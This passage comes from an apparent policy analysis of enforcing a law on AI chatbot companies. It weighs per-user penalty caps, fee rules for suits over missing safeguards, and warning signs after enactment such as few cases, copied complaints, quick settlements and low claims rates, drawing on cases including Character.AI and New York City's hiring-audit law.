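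The assumed $5 million penalty is also uncertain. A children's health network and its technology manager agreed to pay New York and Connecticut $2.7 million over a 2024 data breach, according to Law360's *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach*. The proposed Meta settlement is much larger, at $17 billion according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). A $2.7 million penalty would leave officials further behind in the ranking, while a $20 million penalty would tie them with the capped version.

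The $4 million cap is flawed because it doesn't rise with the number of users affected. Character.AI had more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). If a missing disclosure cost each account holder $5, the harm would be about $105 million, and the cap would be under 4% of that. A cap of $20 per affected user would still be $4 million for 200,000 users, but it would rise as more users were affected. For 21 million accounts it would be $420 million, so it also needs an upper limit tied to the company's net worth.

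For the missing safeguards, the ranking depends mostly on the family's chance of winning. Even with one-way fees, a suit is worth filing only if that chance is above 60 percent. At 55 percent, the suit loses $12,500 on average. Defining a safeguard as "reasonable measures" could easily lower a sound claim's chance below 60 percent, while listing the required responses to a suicidal message would keep it above that threshold. If legal costs fell below $70,000, perhaps because AI tools did much of the work, the suit would be worth filing even without a fee clause.

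Under the revised act, all failures to disclose to the same user would count as one violation, and a class could recover up to $20 per affected user or a set share of the company's net worth, whichever was less. This cap would also apply to mass arbitration, because 5,000 individual claims of $1,000 would otherwise exceed the $4 million. For missing safeguards, an injured person could recover full actual damages outside the cap, with one-way fees and a multiplier of up to 1.5. Officials could enforce both duties, but any penalty for a missing disclosure would count toward the cap.

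### Warning signs after enactment

Some assumptions can only be tested once the law is in force. If nobody has brought a case after several years, companies may be obeying the law, or violations may be going unnoticed. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency enforcing the law reviewed 32 of the published audits and found one problem, while the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the agency. A low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

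A new law can also go unused while officials pursue the same conduct in other ways. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) finds that attorneys general are relying on older consumer, licensing, privacy and advertising laws instead of new AI statutes. The count should include cases brought under those older laws.

Identical complaints may mean that lawyers are copying a form, or that many companies bought the same faulty software. Whether anyone was hurt matters more than whether the complaints match. In testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2016), a critic of class actions reported that in the most common type of case he studied, the settling plaintiff did not allege harm. He also cautioned that nobody yet had enough evidence to compare class actions with arbitration in general.

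Quick settlements are a bad sign if the company carries on as before, and a promise to change may not last. After families sued, Character.AI added links to mental health resources and barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. When it went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general warned that these limits were voluntary and a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company says the buyer is committed to keeping its safety standards and will not receive minors' accounts, but a court order would be firmer than that commitment.

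Even a well-chosen cap can produce too small a sanction if few users file claims. Suppose the company settles the disclosure case for $2 million, a quarter goes to the lawyers, and each user can claim $7.50. If 4 percent of users file claims and the unclaimed money returns to the company, the company pays $60,000 to users and $500,000 to the lawyers, or $560,000 in total. The expected sanction falls from $1 million to $280,000, hardly more than when only officials can enforce the law.

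That 4 percent is the weighted average from the Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), the study cited in the Facebook case. Better notices help only a little. Carlton Fields' *Take Notice* gives claims rates of about 10 percent for mailed packets with a claim form and 6 percent for postcards. Paperwork requirements have a larger effect. JD Supra's *FTC seeks information on class action* cites Consumer Financial Protection Bureau data in which claims rates fell by nearly 90 percent, apparently where people had to supply documents. Most people cash a settlement check that arrives without their having to file a claim, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices* (2019), so the forms are a larger obstacle than indifference.

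| Warning sign | What to check first | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No cases in years | Test a sample of products, make trial complaints, and count cases under older laws | Fund routine checks; if officials still don't act, let users or qualified groups sue after giving notice |
| Identical complaints | Read a random sample for evidence of real use and real harm | Require harm for minor breaches, allow one chance to cure, and make repeat filers of groundless claims pay the defendant's fees |
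| Quick settlements without changed conduct | Test the product six months after the settlement | Require a court order that names the change, binds any buyer of the business, and delays part of the lawyers' fee until the company complies |
| Low claims rates | Compare the money users received with the lawyers' fee and the money returned to the company | Pay users automatically, drop demands for documents, ban the return of unclaimed money, and base the fee on what users receive |
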